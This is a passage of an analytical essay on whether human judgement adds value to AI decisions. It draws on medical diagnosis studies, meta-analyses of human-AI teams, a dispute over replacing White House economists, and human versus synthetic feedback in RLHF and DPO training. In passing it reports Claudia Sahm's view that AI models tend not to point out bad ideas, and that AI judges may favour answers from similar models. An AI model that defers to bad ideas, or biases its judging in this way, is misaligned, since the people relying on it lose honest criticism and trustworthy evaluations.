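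The information was real, but its value depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so each algorithm made 42 errors, all false alarms. The radiologist just mentioned would have made 41 errors, with 24 false alarms and 17 missed patients who were ill. Another radiologist also made 41, and the third made 51. Consulting a radiologist about this group therefore achieves almost nothing if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, but it could be well worth doing if false alarms are much worse, for example because they lead to a risky procedure.

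The radiologists in the study saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so they contributed better judgement of the same image, not additional facts about the patient. A better algorithm could remove that advantage. The study also treated the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so radiologists who share their colleagues' habits, including bad ones, would look more accurate than they are.

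In another of their tests, people looked at photographs of teams who attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which teams got out. The most accurate group of participants was right 67.3% of the time, and a model using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. The human guesses still tracked the outcome within every set of photographs that the model could not separate further. The class of models was infinite but contained only small decision trees, and modern image models can use far more of a photograph than 33 features.

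For the bleeding patients, the method reduced the 669 groups to seven. Alur and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions still carried extra information, but that adding them to the predictions did not significantly reduce the mean squared error over all patients (0.1362 with the doctors, 0.1442 without). The information was more useful for deciding when to consult a doctor. One policy consulted doctors about a single group and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who did not need admission, it reduced the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. It also admitted 97.4% of the serious cases, but a hospital would probably reject it because clinical guidelines set the standard at 99%. Still, a result like this is more useful to an employer than an overall assessment of doctors, because it identifies the patients for whom a doctor's opinion matters most.

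### From a test to an amount

A p-value can't tell a hospital whether a doctor's information is worth paying for. For that, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* defines the agent-complementary information value. For a human signal H and a machine's output A, it is

ACIV(H; A) = R(A, H) − R(A)

where R is the best average payoff that a decision-maker could achieve with the signals in brackets. This is the marginal value v(H | A) again, with payoffs in place of losses, but it comes with a practical recipe. One trains a model to predict the outcome from the machine's past outputs, and a second model to predict it from those outputs and the person's judgements together. Each model then chooses the action with the best expected payoff, and the average difference in payoff, checked on cases outside the training data, is the estimate.

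The same paper used this measure to compare two AI models for pricing houses, this time by how much each could add to people's guesses. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%. But one of them used two features that the participants could not interpret, and it could add about 75% more to their guesses, measured by squared error.

It also compared radiologists' written reports with five image models, using blood tests to establish the outcome so that radiologists weren't judged by other radiologists' opinions. The reports added information to each model, and each model added information to the reports. But the comparison used only the models' outputs, and a model may have learnt more from an image than its output shows. For example, if an AI answers only "yes" or "no", a person can appear to add information just by saying "probably".

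Amin and colleagues call the value of having both signals, v(A, H), their joint value. If it is greater than v(A) + v(H), the signals reinforce each other, as the two flags for a rare disease did. Amin and colleagues prove that a signal's marginal value can be any non-negative multiple of its value alone. A person's solo performance therefore doesn't limit how little or how much they might add.

They also model how overlap between two signals reduces what one adds to the other. The machine and the person each have some equally informative clues about a quantity, and each reports the average of their clues. If the machine has eight clues and what everyone knew beforehand is worth one more, the machine's report leaves a variance of 1/9, or 0.111. Adding the report of a person with four new clues reduces the variance to 1/13, or 0.077. If the machine already has three of those four clues, the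 variance falls only to 0.107.

Part of the loss in the second case occurs because the person reports an average of the new clue and three old ones. Reporting the new clue separately would have lowered the variance to 0.100. An employer may therefore learn more by asking a shop manager "What do you know that isn't in the system?" than by asking for a sales forecast.

Amin and colleagues use "overlap" to mean the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They argue that it stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided that the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. In the same model, however, the share of the person's clues that the AI has rises as the AI takes in more of the pool. Eventually the person can contribute only clues from outside the pool, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new sensors or new kinds of data can enlarge the pool.

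These values all assume that someone combines the signals correctly. For squared error and some similar measures, Amin and colleagues prove that the actual gain from giving a person an AI's advice equals the AI's marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it. They work out this penalty for people who treat the advice as independent evidence when part of it repeats what they already know. Suppose two-thirds of the AI's clues are familiar to the person, and prior knowledge is as precise as the person's own signal. The advice then makes the person's decisions worse until the AI is about two-thirds as precise as the person. Once the AI is about 1.1 times as precise as the person, it does better alone. But a program that allowed for the overlap would still gain from the person's signal, so the penalty may be a reason to let someone or something else combine the two. (How well real teams use their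 information is a matter for experiments.)

### When extra information changes nothing

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, their errors are independent, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. In 100 typical cases they agree on 66, and the machine is right in 63 of these, or 95.5%. They disagree on 34, and the machine is right in 27 of these, or 79.4%. Knowing only the machine's answer leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the person's answer too reduces this to 0.425, so the person adds about 0.04 bits.

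Those 0.04 bits don't improve a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad. The machine is still right 79.4% of the time when the person disagrees with it, so the best decision is always to follow the machine. The error rate is 10% with or without the person's input.

The person's answer becomes valuable if acting requires more certainty. If a correct action gains 1, a wrong one loses 9, and doing nothing has no effect, then acting is worthwhile only above 90% certainty. In 100 cases where the machine recommends acting, following it every time gains 90 and loses 90. Acting only in the 66 cases where the person agrees gains 63 and loses 27, for a net gain of 36. The person's answer matters for any action that requires between 79.4% and 95.5% certainty. This might include surgery, but probably not choosing a shop's window display.

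The value of the person's information can also become positive if the machine is less sure of some cases than others. Suppose the machine is only 60% sure on a fifth of cases and 97.5% sure on the rest, which still averages 90%. If the person is right 70% of the time on both kinds, following the person on the doubtful fifth raises accuracy by ten percentage points there and two points overall. The person now adds about 0.03 bits on average, fewer than before, but the information is worth more because much of it concerns cases where the decision is in doubt.

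To get those two points, someone has to know which fifth is doubtful. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule for combining a human and an AI generally can't beat both if it uses only their overall accuracy.

The assumption of independent errors also matters. Suppose the person is right 75% of the time when the machine is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong. The person's overall accuracy is still 70%, but they agree with the machine 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so they add no information. An employer who measured only accuracy could not distinguish this person from the one who adds 0.04 bits.

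Real errors probably lie somewhere in between. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder also prove, for a model with normally distributed errors, that any non-redundant signal can reduce squared error if the decision-maker knows exactly how the signals and the outcome are related. In the 90/70 example, too, the person's input reduces the squared error of a probability forecast from 0.090 to 0.084, even though it changes no yes-or-no decision. A gain is harder to guarantee when the decision-maker doesn't know the exact relationship. If the signals' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the decision-maker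 can safely give a second signal some weight with only a minimal belief that it is informative. If the errors are positively correlated, the second signal must be good enough, and the first noisy enough, to offset the correlation. Byun and Wilder's second signal is an AI's forecast, but the same mathematics applies to a system deciding how much to trust an untested employee.

### How the tests mislead

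If the paired cases are poorly matched, the swap test can wrongly indicate that an expert has information the machine lacks. For example, if Ann's blood pressure is slightly worse than Bob's, a doctor may admit Ann for that reason alone, and the test will count the decision as evidence of private knowledge. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who used only the machine's inputs, so the false alarm rate should have been about 5%. When they paired all 500 cases, including those without a close match, the rate was 100%.

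The test can also miss real knowledge when there are too few cases. In another simulation, the machine's inputs were useless and the expert had to say which member of each pair would have the bad outcome. With 200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting the expert's knowledge only if the expert was right about 75% of the time. With 1,200 cases, being right about 60% of the time was enough. Few shop managers have 1,200 comparable forecasts on record, so failing to detect a manager's knowledge will often be only weak evidence that the manager has none.

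A harder problem arises when the expert's decision affects the outcome, because the test assumes it does not. If a doctor correctly senses danger, admits the patient and prevents a crisis, the record looks like a false alarm. The decision can also make an expert look more accurate than they are. A shop manager who expects a good day for umbrellas may order more and sell more only because the shop did not run out. The shop could avoid this by asking the manager to write down a forecast and letting the system place its usual order, but a hospital can't ignore its doctors' warnings for an experiment.

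In the bleeding study, emergency doctors usually decided whether to admit a patient before specialists decided on urgent treatment, and the researchers could check whether patients sent home came back. Alur and colleagues reasonably argue that this greatly reduces the problem. But urgent treatment in hospital counted as a serious outcome, and only patients in hospital could receive it, so admission could itself make a serious outcome more likely to be recorded. The records also missed patients who returned to a hospital outside the system, which would make some mistaken discharges look correct. Both effects would exaggerate what the doctors knew, but the study doesn't show by how much.

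Finally, a positive result can disappear if the machine gains the expert's extra information, even if the expert hasn't changed. In the simulation with X and U, the test detected the expert's extra knowledge 94% of the time. When Alur and colleagues included U in the machine's inputs, the rate fell to 3%, about what chance would produce. If blood thinners explain the emergency doctors' advantage, adding a question about them to the admission form might remove much of it.

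After a positive result, someone judging a particular role should go back to the pairs that the expert separated correctly and ask what the expert noticed. If a machine could have that information, the evaluator should supply it and run the test again. An advantage that survives several rounds is much better evidence that the role depends on a human source than one that has passed only once.

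## Measuring whether human judgement improves AI decisions

A radiologist may notice things an AI misses and still make its diagnoses worse by overruling it when it is right. A formal test of whether the radiologist has information the AI lacks therefore can't show whether a hospital should pair them. To find that out, researchers have to test the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the pair on the same cases, and compare the pair with whichever did better alone.

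A study that doesn't test the AI on its own can make a human-AI team look successful even when the AI would do better alone. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 90%, and the doctor using the AI 82%. The team is 12 points more accurate than the doctor alone but 8 points less accurate than the AI alone. A company selling the AI will probably quote the first number, but the second matters more for the claim that people stay valuable for what they contribute.

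*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* includes the right three tests. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, a language model diagnosed the same 40, and the physicians then diagnosed them again with the model's suggestions. But the physicians always worked alone first and repeated the cases on the same day, so a second look could account for part of any improvement. A control group that reconsidered its answers without the AI would measure that effect.

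### From chess teams to meta-analyses

Much of the early optimism about such teams came from chess. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that human and machine teams dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in getting the engines to look deeply into the right positions.

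Engines have since become so strong that a human partner makes them play worse. Some simple arithmetic shows why this tends to happen. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then

team accuracy = p + (1 − p)c − pw

and the team beats the AI only if

c/w > p/(1 − p)

If an AI is right 60% of the time, a person reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers they correct is more than 1.5 times the share of right answers they spoil. That ratio must exceed 9 for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. Someone who spoils 2% of right answers can still improve the 90% AI's accuracy by correcting a fifth of its errors, but can't improve the 99% AI's accuracy even by correcting every error.

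*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments. In one, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the pair with 69%.

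These two examples fit the general pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which human-AI pairs tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. This suggests that people may not remain useful partners after AI overtakes them, but the comparison is between different experiments, and the tasks differed in other ways too. Pairs also did better at creating content than at making decisions, though far fewer experiments had looked at creative work.

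Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates as new studies appear, suggests that language models haven't changed the result. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results comparing people who had AI with people who did not. Having AI improved performance by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The older estimate of 0.23 lies inside that interval, so this doesn't show that teams have become worse.

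Only 171 of the results, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI's performance alone. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

The benchmark is slightly too strict, because picking the better party after seeing the scores rewards luck as well as ability. If a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 80% and each judges 100 cases, the higher of their two scores will average about 82.3%, and a team that was also 80% accurate would appear to lose. This can't explain a case like the hotel reviews, where one party was far ahead. The results behind the averages also vary widely. *AutoAnalysis* attributes about 94% of the spread in the 171 results to real differences between studies, so an employer shouldn't treat the average as a forecast for a particular job.

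### How teams lose value

A human-AI team can fail even when the person has useful information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the image. Seeing the history made the radiologists more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions did not help on average. It improved their assessments when the AI was confident but worsened them when the AI was unsure.

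The experiment suggested that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, so they overrode it too often. They also treated the prediction as independent of what they already knew, although both came largely from the same image. Economists call the second mistake correlation neglect.

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and the X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, so the radiologist should think it 50% likely. The AI has analysed the same shadow and also reports 50%, so its report adds no new information about the patient. A radiologist who treats the report as fresh evidence will multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80%, which might be enough to order an operation.

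The opposite failure is to defer to the AI when it is wrong. Amin and colleagues cite research in which an update that made an AI more accurate could make the team of person and AI less accurate, because people relied on the AI too much. Showing people the AI's reasons does not seem to solve this, and in some studies it made the overreliance worse, perhaps because a fluent explanation is persuasive whether or not the answer is right.

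The damage from double-counting depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. In Amin and colleagues' model, even a weak AI helps when this overlap is small, but when it is very large, the team is never the best choice. Either way, the AI eventually does better alone if people keep misusing its advice in the same way.

### Keeping the signal

One remedy is to take the final decision away from both parties. The person records a probability before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI can't influence it, and a formula combines the two:

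log-odds(disease) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds(AI) + b₂ × log-odds(person)

The log-odds of a probability q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). An analyst estimates b₀, b₁ and b₂ from past cases with known outcomes. If the two opinions rest on entirely separate evidence, b₁ and b₂ should both be 1, and b₀ should correct for counting the starting odds twice, since both opinions include them. If both opinions rest on the same evidence, like the shadow in the X-ray example, b₁ and b₂ should add up to 1 and b₀ should be 0. The formula would then correctly leave the probability in that example at 50%.

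The formula requires a long record of outcomes, which a hospital may have but a small shop probably doesn't. Someone also has to re-estimate the weights whenever the AI changes. People may also put less effort into an opinion if a formula will reduce its influence, and doctors who are legally responsible for a patient may reasonably refuse to let a formula override their judgement. A separate box for facts the AI doesn't have, such as "takes blood thinners", would handle some of the cases where a doctor has good reason to object.

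Another possibility is to divide the cases. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. This uses radiologists' judgement where it is most useful and avoids the difficulty of combining it with the AI's. It also means radiologists would never see many of the X-rays.

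When a person must make the final decision, designers can at least make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking, for example by requiring people to commit to their own answer first. If the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, Amin and colleagues' results imply that it may be best not to show its advice at all.

### What a contest between AI and doctors leaves open

In October 2026 Microsoft published further results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard published cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians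 47%.

An early version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the contest. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI could then ask questions and order tests, and a program with the full case notes supplied the answers. The 21 doctors, all generalists, used the same text interface as the AI. They worked without references and spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

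The AI's lead is too large to dismiss, and letting doctors look things up did not come close to closing it. But the study did not test doctors working with the AI, and we can't work out how well they would do together from their two overall scores. At the published rates, the AI gets 17 of 100 cases wrong, and the scores don't show how many of those 17 a doctor would have got right.

| Where the doctors' 36 correct diagnoses fall | AI's errors a doctor gets right | Most that the two could score together |
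|---|---|---|
| All on cases the AI also solves | 0 | 83 |
| Independently of the AI's | About 6 | About 89 |
| On as many of the AI's errors as possible | 17 | 100 |

The true value is probably nearer the top of the table, because a case the AI gets wrong is likely to be hard for a generalist too. Even achieving the result in the middle row would require someone to know which diagnosis to believe. By the formula for teams, a doctor who changed 5% of this AI's correct answers to wrong ones would have to correct more than 24% of its errors to break even.

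Everyone worked from the same written findings, so the contest also couldn't measure what a doctor learns by seeing a patient in person, such as the patient's fear of his wife.

One of the cases shows that human input can matter even when no doctor is needed to interpret it. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. Microsoft's system, which used the same model in a more structured way, worked out that it should ask about hand sanitiser. It still needed the patient to admit drinking it, and his answer led to the right diagnosis for $795.

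epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. It suggests using such models for second opinions until further trials are done. That is sensible caution, but a contest doesn't test second opinions, and the experiments on teams give some reason to worry about how doctors would use them.

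Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. With both opinions on every patient, researchers could calculate what each adds to the other, if they compare the results patient by patient and not just the two averages.

### Evidence that people are still involved

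In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure is useful evidence about how the company works, but it doesn't measure how much the humans improve the code, because there was no comparison with the same changes made by AI alone.

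The figure also counts every change equally, however much effort or information the human contributed. An engineer who spent a day finding a subtle error and one who typed a single sentence could each account for one change. "Steering" may mean correcting the AI, or only telling it what the company wants, which even a perfect programmer would need to know. The figure also doesn't show whether a human would have improved the remaining 12%.

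Demand for radiologists is an equally poor guide to whether they improve an AI's reading of scans. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that demand for them has risen, partly because the population is ageing, and that some American hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign reports. Hospitals may well need them for some of this work even if they add nothing to the AI's reading of the scan.

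### Could AI replace White House economists?

The same difficulty arises in a dispute among American economists about the Council of Economic Advisers, a small White House office that advises the president. Jason Furman, who chaired it under Barack Obama, said in October 2026 that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of its staff. After an angry response, he argued in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that about ten people with AI could do most of the work that about 35 people did when he ran the Council.

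Furman bases this largely on his own career. As a junior economist there under Bill Clinton, he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that work. He thinks the chair's job is safer because it consists mostly of meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He says the difference has nothing to do with talent or seniority. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, who spend more time running meetings and building coalitions, may be safer than senior economists at his old office.

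*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects the objections to Furman's original remark. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under Joe Biden, said that its analysis has to fit the president's agenda, and that "reading-the-room is paramount". This is a claim about local knowledge, which Furman's ten people could still provide. Casey Mulligan, who served on Donald Trump's council, had built AI tools at two federal offices. He found that the offices needed more economists because faster research increased the demand for it, but this doesn't show what economists know that the AI doesn't.

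The most direct challenge came from Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked for Furman. She first asked where senior economists would come from without junior jobs. In a later column, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), she argued that the council's most important work is stopping bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, who won a Nobel prize in economics, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo at the council in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs.

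Sahm thinks AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, whereas staff economists do, partly because many are on loan from universities and lose little by saying no. New recruits can be especially good at it because they have not yet absorbed all the profession's assumptions, and a puzzled look from one of them can make a team reconsider. She accepts that AI would speed up the work and catch mistakes.

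Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, divides knowledge work into producing something, checking that it is correct, and judging whether it is what was wanted. Furman's case about production is plausible, and he knows the junior job from experience. Sahm's case is mainly about judgement, and listing the reports that AI could have written doesn't rebut it. Furman agrees that his smaller staff would need criticism, since he expects them to talk constantly with outside economists who would challenge their ideas, but he and Sahm disagree about whether it has to come from twenty people on the payroll.

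An adviser's objection is informative only if the adviser is more likely to object to bad ideas than to good ones. A president could instruct an AI to object, much as Microsoft's diagnostic system already includes a role called Dr. Challenger, whose task is to argue against the leading diagnosis. But if the AI objected to everything, its objections wouldn't help the president identify bad ideas. Sahm's economists may have an advantage here because nobody told them to object.

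So far both sides have argued mostly from experience. Researchers could test Sahm's claim by giving old policy proposals to an AI, to a group of junior economists, and to the same economists working with the AI, then checking which of them objected to the proposals that failed and accepted the good ones. The proposals would have to be obscure enough that the AI had not read how they turned out. The pressure of telling a president no would be harder to reproduce.

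## Replacing human feedback in the training of AI

A data labeller whose choices help train an AI can affect every answer it gives afterwards, while a doctor who checks the AI's diagnosis helps one patient at a time. This makes labellers' judgements valuable to AI companies, but it also gives the companies a strong reason to find a cheaper source.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how human preferences are usually used to train a chatbot. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then to imitate good answers that people have written. It then learns from preference data, which are records of which of several outputs people prefer. In one record from a public dataset called PRISM, two models answered a question about who is president of South Africa. The participant preferred the answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and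 suggested checking a recent source over the one that named Jacob Zuma.

A second model, the reward model, learns from many such records to give each answer a score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If answer a scores one point more than answer b, people should choose a 73% of the time, and if it scores two points more, 88%. The reward model learns the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The chatbot then answers new questions, and training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

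A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the reward model. It treats the change in the chatbot's own probabilities as the score:

r(a) = β × log(new probability of a / old probability of a)

The constant β controls how much training may change the chatbot. If β is 1, and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of the other, the formula implies that people choose the first answer 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the chatbot until these implied percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

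### How the need for human data rose and fell

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it had only the rules and games against itself to learn from. It could learn without people because the rules determine who has won.

Conversation has no such rules, and chat models made human data important again. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on answers written by people and on their comparisons of model answers. The same year, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit a list of principles written by people, and an AI evaluator chooses between pairs of answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators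 had no statistically significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and those trained on human feedback, at least for summaries and helpful dialogue.

In mathematics and programming, automatic checks have made even the AI evaluator unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned largely from rewards for answers that a program could verify. Liu and colleagues regard such rewards as an addition to human feedback, because a program can't easily check whether an answer's tone is right.

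### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on human preference data or model-generated synthetic data. They trained three small open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to give helpful answers and to summarise forum posts.

To make the synthetic data, one language model took on a random persona, wrote a conversation or a post, and produced two replies or summaries. A larger model judged each pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. Each of the three models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the comparisons with DPO. For 2,048 test questions, another AI judge compared each model's answers with reference answers.

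| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one human example | About $1.30 | About $1.30 |
| Cost of one synthetic example | 1.0 cents | 1.9 cents |
| What $1,000 buys | 769 human or about 98,000 synthetic | 769 human or about 51,500 synthetic |
| Results at equal budgets, up to $1,000 | Synthetic as good or better | Synthetic as good or better |
| Human data at $13,000, against the best synthetic result | Better for two of the three models | Worse for all three |

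Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off or got worse. Human data improved results slowly and sometimes made them worse at first. Without any training, Qwen's summaries beat the reference 41% of the time. After training on $300 of human data, they won only 20% of the time. With $13,000 of human data they won 52% of the time, still well below what synthetic data achieved.

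The $1.30 is an estimate based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, but Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at any price from $1.00 to $1.60. The source of the human data mattered more. When they inferred preferences from Reddit scores, all three models ended up worse than before training, perhaps because people on Reddit also vote for jokes and for comments that happen to be visible.

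Price explains only part of the result on summarisation. A few hundred dollars buys 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic examples, not many more than the 10,000 human examples in the $13,000 set, yet the synthetic ones did better. One possible reason is that the models imitated the preferred answers as well as learning from the comparisons. The human summarisation data came from a 2020 project, and a newer model may have written better summaries to imitate. In that case, the experiment is weaker evidence of whose preferences were more informative.

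The AI judge is another reason for caution, since such judges can favour answers from models like themselves. The researchers checked the judge against two members of their team on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other, but 50 comparisons is a small sample.

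The synthetic data also depended on people. The models that generated and judged it had learned from human data, and each generation prompt included a human conversation or post as a guide to style. The penny per example doesn't cover these human contributions, but a developer today doesn't have to pay for them again. The study is therefore good evidence that one more ordinary human label is now worth little for tasks like these, but poor evidence that AI could have reached this point without human labels. Banerjee and colleagues warn that larger models might give different results.

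### Using people to correct AI labels

Combining human and synthetic data did not help. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. For Llama's summaries, every mixture won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

Human labels are better used to measure the AI's bias than simply pooled with the AI's labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs that people have also judged, the AI prefers the longer answer 72% of the time and people 60%. The AI appears to overstate people's preference for longer answers by 12 points, so a better estimate of that preference across the full set is 58%. The paper applies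 the same kind of correction to the training objective, and this outperformed simple mixtures of human and AI labels in its experiments.

A correction based on a few human labels is itself noisy, and if the AI's bias is small, the correction may do more harm than the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how much weight the human labels should get when AI labels are plentiful:

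weight = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in the human signal that the AI's labels can't account for. With 100 human labels and S equal to 1, the weight is 0.96 if the bias is 0.5, but only 0.20 if the bias is 0.05. The weight goes to zero as the bias disappears. But a developer needs human labels to estimate the bias, as Frankel and colleagues do. As AI labellers improve, people's work may shift from producing the training data to auditing it, which needs far fewer people.

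Bias also limits how much synthetic data is worth adding. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) defines the value of synthetic data as the information it adds minus penalties for its noise and bias. Suppose we estimate a quantity by averaging 100 real measurements, each with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 0.010. Synthetic measurements are equally noisy but about 0.12 too high on average. Adding 50 of them reduces the error to 0.0083. Adding 200 brings it back to 0.010, and with still more it approaches 0.015.

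### What synthetic data can and cannot add

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on all these methods. Let W be what people want, D the data collected from them, M a model trained on the data, and S the synthetic data that the model produces. If each of these depends on W only through the one before it, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. There are two ways to add up what the data and the model together reveal about W:

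I(W; D) + I(W; M | D) = I(W; M) + I(W; D | M)

Someone who already has the data learns nothing more about W from the model, so I(W; M | D) is zero. Since I(W; D | M) can't be negative, I(W; M) can't exceed I(W; D). The same argument applies to the step from the model to the synthetic data.

For example, suppose a customer is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and a shop's record of this has a 90% chance of being right. The record then contains 0.53 bits about the customer. If a model learns the record with a 5% chance of error, its answer has an 86% chance of being right and contains 0.42 bits. Even if the model generates a million synthetic reviews based on that answer, together they contain at most 0.42 bits about the customer.

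Synthetic data therefore can't add information about what people want beyond what was in the data they supplied, and neither can simulated survey respondents. Under the inequality, a model can still cheaply make unlimited copies of what it has learned and average out people's mistakes. If nine labellers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. A model that has learned the majority view can then give better labels than any of the nine. This may partly explain why Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data did so well.

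A model can also learn new facts by testing its work against the world. If T is the result of a test, the limit becomes

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; T | D)

so the test can raise the model's knowledge of W by at most what it reveals about W. Running a program shows whether it works, but says little about whether the customer wanted it. A month's sales figures would say more about that. They come from customers, but nobody has to hire customers to answer questions, because D includes everything that people write, buy and click on.

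AlphaZero learned a great deal from rules that fit on a page. This is consistent with the inequality because, as Finzi and colleagues explain, standard information theory assumes unlimited computing power. To an observer with such power, AlphaZero discovered nothing, since the rules of chess already determine the best move. Real computers have limited power, so working out the move is an achievement. An AI could similarly work out preferences that people have never stated but that follow from ones they have stated. For example, someone who refuses to fly or board a ship probably won't want a holiday on a remote island.

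More computing power can't answer a question that the data leave open. Ba and colleagues prove a version of this for their linear model. If a café has no data on people who drink decaffeinated coffee, and a model predicts that they would pay $1 extra for it, either they would pay the $1 or the model is wrong by $1. More predictions from the same model can't show which is true, but data from a few real customers could.

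### Training on a model's own output

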